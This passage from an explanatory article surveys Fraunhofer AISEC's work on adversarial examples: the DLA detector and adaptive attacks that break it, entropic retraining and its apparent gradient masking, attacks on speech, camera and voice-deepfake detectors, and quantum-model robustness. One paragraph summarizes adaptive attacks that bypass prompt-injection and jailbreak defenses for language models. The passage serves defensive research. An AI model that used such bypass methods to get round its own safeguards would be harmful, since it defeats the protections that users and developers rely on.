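Comparisons of DLA with competing detectors are harder to interpret. When introducing DLA, Sperl compares it with other methods only in concept, arguing that a numerical comparison would mean little because developers often tune their methods to a particular dataset. The group itself later compared DLA with ML-LOO, but only against attackers who did not know about the detector.

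The group also contributed to *Security of AI-Systems* (2022), a guide from Germany's national cybersecurity authority, the Federal Office for Information Security. Böttinger, Schulze and Sperl wrote its chapter on best practices with seven co-authors from the Federal Office, another Fraunhofer institute and the testing company TÜViT. The guide, which Fraunhofer AISEC hosts on its website, covers adversarial examples as well as attacks that tamper with training data or extract private information from a model.

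The guide's recommendations cover only existing methods. It warns that new attacks may defeat them and urges readers to keep reassessing the advice. It also considers the system around the network. The risk is low, for example, if a user can submit only one query or if the network only makes a recommendation to a human expert, and high if queries are unlimited or the system acts on its own. Sperl's thesis, submitted ten months after the guide, omits the 2021 paper that broke DLA, although the guide's bibliography includes it.

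### Detection as a defense today

Researchers are still developing detectors, including ones that rely on a network's internal signals. *GraphRectify* (2026) is about transferring a detector from one network to another, which would address a limitation of DLA, whose alarm model learns the activations of one target model. *GraphRectify* cites a 2025 detector that looks for inconsistencies between layers and a 2026 detector that examines the path from input to output. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) proposes another way to train a detector.

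Such defenses have a poor record, however. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defenses and others break them with adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors, later attacks broke seven of nine defenses accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues then broke all thirteen defenses they examined from 2018 to 2020. The paper concludes that no current defense combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and the ability to scale to large models. DLA fits this pattern, since it appeared at a respected conference in 2020 and an adaptive attack broke it the following year.

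Most of these attacks assume full access to the model and the defense, which many real attackers lack. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes that adaptive attacks by people who can only query a system remain largely unexplored, although it shows that even leading defenses of one type fail against them. A detector might therefore still be useful against weaker attackers.

Sperl tested DLA on black-box attacks, using adversarial examples transferred from a substitute network. An alarm model trained on all the attacks detected them with an F1 score of 0.93 to 0.95 on MNIST, but only 0.74 to 0.75 on CIFAR10. These examples were not designed to evade the alarm model, so it is unclear how well DLA would work against an attacker who knows about it but can only send queries.

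The same problem has reappeared with language models. Developers use detectors against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks bypassed all eight published defenses against one form of prompt injection, with success rates above 50%. Nasr and colleagues achieved success rates above 90% against twelve defenses designed to stop users from getting a model to break its safety rules. *Beyond Pattern Matching* concludes that scoring 10% better on a fixed benchmark typically doesn't make a detector harder to evade for an attacker who adapts to it.

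It recommends combining signals that work in different ways, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once, and using information that attackers cannot easily manipulate, such as where a piece of text came from. Running DLA and DA3G together would hardly meet this standard, because both derive their signals from the same image and target model, and the two signals overlap heavily. Combining defenses also does not guarantee protection. A 2017 paper by He and colleagues, subtitled "Ensembles of weak defenses are not strong", appears in the bibliography of the 2022 federal guide.

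## Training for robustness, and work on speech and quantum models

Entropic retraining is the group's attempt to make the target model itself harder to fool, which a detector does not do. It continues training an already trained network with an extra loss term meant to imitate the effects of adversarial training. Sperl and Böttinger (2020) introduced the method in *Optimizing Information Loss Towards Robust Neural Networks*. Sperl's thesis tests it more thoroughly, with less favorable results.

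### Two measures borrowed from information theory

Sperl and Böttinger first studied how adversarial training affects a network's activations. Terzi and colleagues had found that this training reduces the information in a network. Ilyas and colleagues had argued that a robust network has to discard features that help it classify but mean nothing to a person.

To measure something similar, Sperl and Böttinger adapted Shannon entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. They replaced the probabilities p with the activations h of a layer's neurons:

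E(hᵢ) = −Σⱼ hⱼ log hⱼ.

The first measure, EN, divides this value by the number of neurons Nᵢ in the layer and averages over all M layers:

EN = (1/M) Σᵢ E(hᵢ)/Nᵢ.

The second, ET, is the average drop in E from one layer to the next:

ET = (1/(M−1)) Σᵢ [E(hᵢ) − E(hᵢ₊₁)] = (E(h₁) − E(h_M))/(M−1).

Sperl and Böttinger describe ET as a measure of how information flows through the network, but the middle layers' E values cancel out when the drops between layers are averaged. If four layers have E values of 8, 3, 6 and 2, the drops are 5, −3 and 4, and their average is 2, as it would be with any other values for the two middle layers.

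Unlike probabilities, activations can also exceed 1 and need not add up to 1. An activation of 0.5 adds 0.35 to E, while one of 60 subtracts 246. The published EN values for LeNet5 stay near 0.01 even though some of its activations seem to reach the dozens during retraining. The code therefore probably rescales each layer's activations first, though neither publication mentions this.

Sperl and Böttinger adversarially trained LeNet5 on MNIST for 200 epochs and computed the measures EN and ET every five epochs. EN fell and ET rose as FGSM attacks succeeded less often.

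### Retraining without adversarial examples

Entropic retraining tries to produce the rise in ET directly. Its loss is

L = L_class + λ · (ÊT − σ · ET)².

L_class is the usual classification loss on the original images, ET is the value before retraining, and ÊT is the current value. The target is ET multiplied by a factor σ above 1. For LeNet5, σ was 1.65, so a starting value of 0.20 would give a target of 0.33. The penalty shrinks as ÊT approaches the target and grows if ÊT overshoots it. For the CIFAR10 model, σ was only 1.01, so the target was 1% above the starting value. The weight λ was 1 in every case, and Sperl did not search extensively for better settings.

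On LeNet5, retraining raised ET as intended. It also lowered EN, which is not part of the loss, and FGSM succeeded less and less often. Sperl and Böttinger concluded that the method "mimics" adversarial training. But adversarial training may raise ET only as a side effect of making a network robust, and a network can reach the same ET in other ways, especially since only two layers count toward it. The claim that the method mimics adversarial training no longer appears in the abstract of the workshop version.

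The reduction in computation is also uncertain. Retraining took 200 epochs on the two smaller datasets and 500 on CIFAR10, eight to twenty times as many as the original training. Neither publication reports training times. Shafahi and colleagues had meanwhile found a way to do adversarial training with much less computation, by reusing gradients that ordinary training already computes.

### Results after retraining

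The thesis covers four models, including KerasExF, a small network for Fashion-MNIST. The table gives values before and after retraining. Lower success rates for PGD and larger mean distances for DeepFool and C&W indicate a more robust model.

| Model | Clean accuracy | PGD success (l-infinity) | PGD success (l2) | DeepFool distance (l2) | C&W distance (l2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 (MNIST) | 99.1% → 97.7% | 99.9% → 18.1% | 99.1% → 8.3% | 1.63 → 0.57 | 1.27 → 0.43 |
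| KerasExM (MNIST) | 99.1% → 99.1% | 99.8% → 2.4% | 99.5% → 1.8% | 1.63 → 1.01 | 1.24 → 0.79 |
| KerasExF (Fashion-MNIST) | 91.7% → 90.9% | 100% → 24.8% | 99.6% → 16.5% | 0.35 → 0.21 | 0.31 → 0.18 |
| KerasExC (CIFAR10) | 81.7% → 85.0% | 100% → 85.2% | 99.7% → 73.5% | 0.21 → 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.17 |

The models for the two simpler kinds of image became much more robust to PGD, and the CIFAR10 model only slightly more. But the first three models became easier to fool with C&W and DeepFool. On LeNet5, C&W succeeded with changes only a third as large as before, and the l-infinity version of DeepFool succeeded on all three models with changes 17% to 36% smaller. KerasExC became slightly more robust to both versions of DeepFool but 11% less robust to C&W.

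Clean accuracy barely fell, and on CIFAR10 it rose by 3.3 points. The 500 extra epochs may explain the rise, since the original network had trained for only 50. Sperl did not run a control that continued ordinary training for the same time, which would have separated the effect of the new loss from that of longer training.

### Probabilities and raw scores

These results come from attacks on the networks' raw class scores, which Sperl calls linear outputs. The attacks in the 2020 paper targeted only networks that end in a softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so adding or removing it doesn't change the network's classification, and an image that fools a network with softmax also fools the same network without it.

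The measured robustness depends heavily on whether the attack uses the network's softmax outputs or its raw scores. DeepFool needed a mean l2 distance of 4.31 to fool the unprotected LeNet5 through softmax but only 1.63 through the raw scores. Retraining raised the C&W distance on LeNet5 by 152% when measured through softmax but lowered it by 66% when measured through the raw scores. An attacker who knows the network can use either, so the apparent gain offers no protection.

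The method's C&W results were mixed with softmax outputs. The distance rose by 37% on KerasExM but fell by 91% on KerasExF and 30% on KerasExC. The PGD results were almost the same for both kinds of output.

In the 2020 paper, the C&W attack on MNIST often produced completely black images, which Sperl and Böttinger discarded. Without them, C&W fooled even the unprotected LeNet5 only 4.2% of the time, although this attack normally succeeds on almost every image. The fall to 0.6% after retraining is therefore weak evidence of how well the defense works.

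### Real robustness or blocked gradients

PGD and C&W give contradictory pictures of the same retrained networks. On LeNet5, l2 PGD had a budget of 4.5 and succeeded 8.3% of the time, while C&W needed a mean distance of only 0.43. If the mean is 0.43, at most 0.43/4.5, or 9.6%, of the images can have needed a change larger than 4.5. The other 90% have adversarial examples within PGD's budget. The same calculation works for all four models:

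| Model | l2 budget | Images PGD fooled | Images with a C&W example within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 4.5 | 8.3% | at least 90% |
| KerasExM | 4.5 | 1.8% | at least 82% |
| KerasExF | 1.5 | 16.5% | at least 88% |
| KerasExC | 0.95 | 73.5% | at least 82% |

This assumes that C&W found an adversarial example for nearly every image, as it usually does without a limit on distance. The thesis does not give C&W's success rate. Unless C&W failed very often, retraining stopped PGD from finding the adversarial examples but did not remove them.

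Another sign of this in the 2020 paper is that random noise fooled the retrained KerasExM more often than FGSM and BIM did under the same l-infinity limit. The noise lowered accuracy from 99.07% to 98.16%, so it fooled at least 0.9% of the images that the network otherwise classified correctly, while FGSM and BIM fooled 0.06%. If an attack that follows the gradient does worse than random noise, it is getting no useful direction from the gradient. Because BIM takes many steps, it should also do much better than FGSM, as it did on the unprotected network, where its success rate was 99.7% and FGSM's was 59.9%.

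Sperl's supplementary analysis of LeNet5 points to a possible cause. The variance of the activations grew during retraining, and a few neurons in the 84-neuron layer became far more active than the rest. The plotted scale for mean activations goes up to 60 for retraining and 6 for normal training.

Larger activations can produce larger raw scores, which can make PGD fail without making the network more robust. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by 3 points. Softmax then gives the runner-up a probability of about 5%. Multiplying every score by 40 changes no classification, but it increases the lead to 120, and the runner-up's probability becomes too small for single-precision arithmetic to store. It is rounded to zero, and the gradient of the classification loss that PGD follows becomes zero too. PGD uses only the gradient's direction, so it can follow a very small gradient, but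 a zero gradient has no direction. DeepFool and C&W still work because they compare the raw scores. Defensive distillation had failed against C&W for much the same reason.

Sperl interprets the activations differently, suggesting that the retrained networks work "in a less sensitive manner" because fewer neurons contribute to each decision. But on three of the four models, DeepFool and C&W change the classification with smaller changes to the input than before, which contradicts this. He acknowledges that the gap between PGD and the other attacks points to obfuscated gradients, leaves the question to future work and calls the networks only "partially robust".

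Neither publication tests an attack adapted to entropic retraining, and no independent evaluation appears to exist. Stronger tests might have lowered the scores further, but the thesis already contains evidence against the method, since an attacker could simply use C&W.

### How adversarial training compares

Neither publication compares its final results with those of an adversarially trained network, but later benchmarks allow a rough comparison. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) of Fraunhofer SIT, a sister institute of AISEC, examined 186 robust models from RobustBench. This public ranking tests defenses with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. The most robust CIFAR10 model correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of images under attack with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. The 98 models in this category average 87.5% on unaltered images and 53.4% under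 attack.

After entropic retraining, KerasExC classified 85.0% of unaltered images correctly, and PGD attacks succeeded on 85.2% of those. Its accuracy under attack was therefore about 12.6%, measured with a slightly smaller limit (0.03) and a weaker test than the leading model's. The leading model is also far larger than KerasExC, which explains part of the gap.

However, adversarial training lowers accuracy. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR10 models in this category score 7.6 points lower on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. Across four benchmarks, the mean loss ranges from 3.5 to 17.5 points. Only two robust models did better than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. Entropic retraining avoided most of this loss but added little robustness.

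*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists adversarial training among the defenses that withstand adaptive attacks, but notes that it scales poorly to large models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls it a "standard but flawed defense" against inputs designed to make AI systems behave harmfully. Attackers can still bypass safeguards, but developers' work on robustness means that doing so takes much more effort.

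### Attacks on speech and in the physical world

Other AISEC researchers, Dörr, Markert and colleagues, tested in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples* (2020) whether altered speech still fools a recognition system when the recording starts slightly late or is played through a loudspeaker. They found that existing examples depended on exact timing. Adding less than 0.05 seconds of silence was enough to defeat the Carlini and Wagner attack on DeepSpeech, which Sperl had also used to test DLA. Examples designed to tolerate such shifts did so almost perfectly. They also worked better over a loudspeaker, but the transcripts were still far from the sentence the attacker wanted.

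In the same research project, AISEC fooled the object-recognition system YOLOv3 through a camera. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Putting AI systems to the test with ‘Creation Attacks’*, the system classified a colorful Fraunhofer logo on a smartphone as a car. The attack pattern kept working under changes in light and color because the researchers had simulated such changes while creating it.

Sperl and Böttinger later contributed to *DeePen* (2025), which tests detectors of artificially generated voices. Slight alterations to a recording let fake voices pass both commercial and open-source detectors. Retraining the detectors on altered recordings helped against only some of the manipulations.

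### Quantum and classical models under attack

AISEC's more recent work on adversarial examples includes quantum machine learning, in which a quantum circuit with adjustable settings replaces a neural network. West and colleagues had found that attacks designed for classical networks failed on quantum models, and suspected that quantum models might be inherently more robust. In *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024) tested this idea with simulated circuits.

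They created 1,000 training and 200 test images of four simple symbols, each 16 × 16 pixels. With such symbols it is clear which changes are meaningful. For instance, an attacker should add a vertical bar to turn a minus sign into a plus sign. Changes elsewhere suggest that the model relies on irrelevant pixels.

The study compared two quantum models and two classical ones. The first quantum model, with eight qubits and 1,536 trainable parameters, feeds the pixels into the circuit repeatedly as rotation angles ("re-upload encoding"). The second stores the whole image in the initial quantum state ("amplitude encoding"). The classical models were a small convolutional network and a "Fourier network", which sums sine and cosine waves and so resembles the first quantum model mathematically.

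All four models learned the task almost perfectly but lost much of their accuracy under PGD attacks with l-infinity limits of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Attacks also transferred from classical to quantum models. With a limit of 0.1, adversarial examples made for the Fourier network lowered the accuracy of the re-upload model by 0.5. The amplitude-encoding model resisted attacks made for the other models but not those made for itself, so testing it only with transferred attacks would have made it look robust.

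Wendlinger and colleagues also calculated Lipschitz bounds. With a bound of L, a change of size d in the input changes the output by at most L · d, so a lower bound guarantees more stability. They could lower the bound by regularization, here by penalizing large weights on the input during training.

| Model | Bound after 20 epochs | Bound after 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Re-upload, no regularization | 73.11 | 106.33 |
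| Re-upload, regularization 0.1 | 18.18 | 19.77 |
| Re-upload, regularization 0.2 | 13.50 | 11.83 |
| Fourier network | 25.38 | not reported |
| Convolutional network | 20.24 | not reported |

Longer training without regularization raised the bound and made the quantum model easier to fool. The regularized model better resisted attacks transferred from the Fourier network, and direct attacks on it concentrated more on meaningful pixels.

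Even the lowest bound, 11.83, guarantees little at the strengths tested. A change of 0.1 in each of 256 pixels has an l2 size of 1.6, so the bound allows the outputs to change by about 19 (11.83 × 1.6), far more than they can. The bounds are useful for comparing models, but the evidence that regularization helps comes from the experiments.

Fraunhofer AISEC's *Quantum and Classical AI Security* reports that quantum models are not generally more robust intrinsically than classical ones. *SoK* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The quantum models it tested handled false labels in the training data better than classical models did, but were substantially more vulnerable to gradient-based attacks.

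Researchers from AISEC, the Federal Office for Information Security and two companies attacked a quantum neural network running on a real trapped-ion computer (Brügmann, Herr et al., 2026, *An End-to-End Multi-Stage Kill-Chain Attack on Quantum Neural Networks*). They first gathered information about the model, then calculated an adversarial perturbation and applied it through crosstalk, in which operations on one qubit unintentionally affect its neighbors. Because the perturbation arises in the hardware, a defense that checks only the submitted input would miss it.
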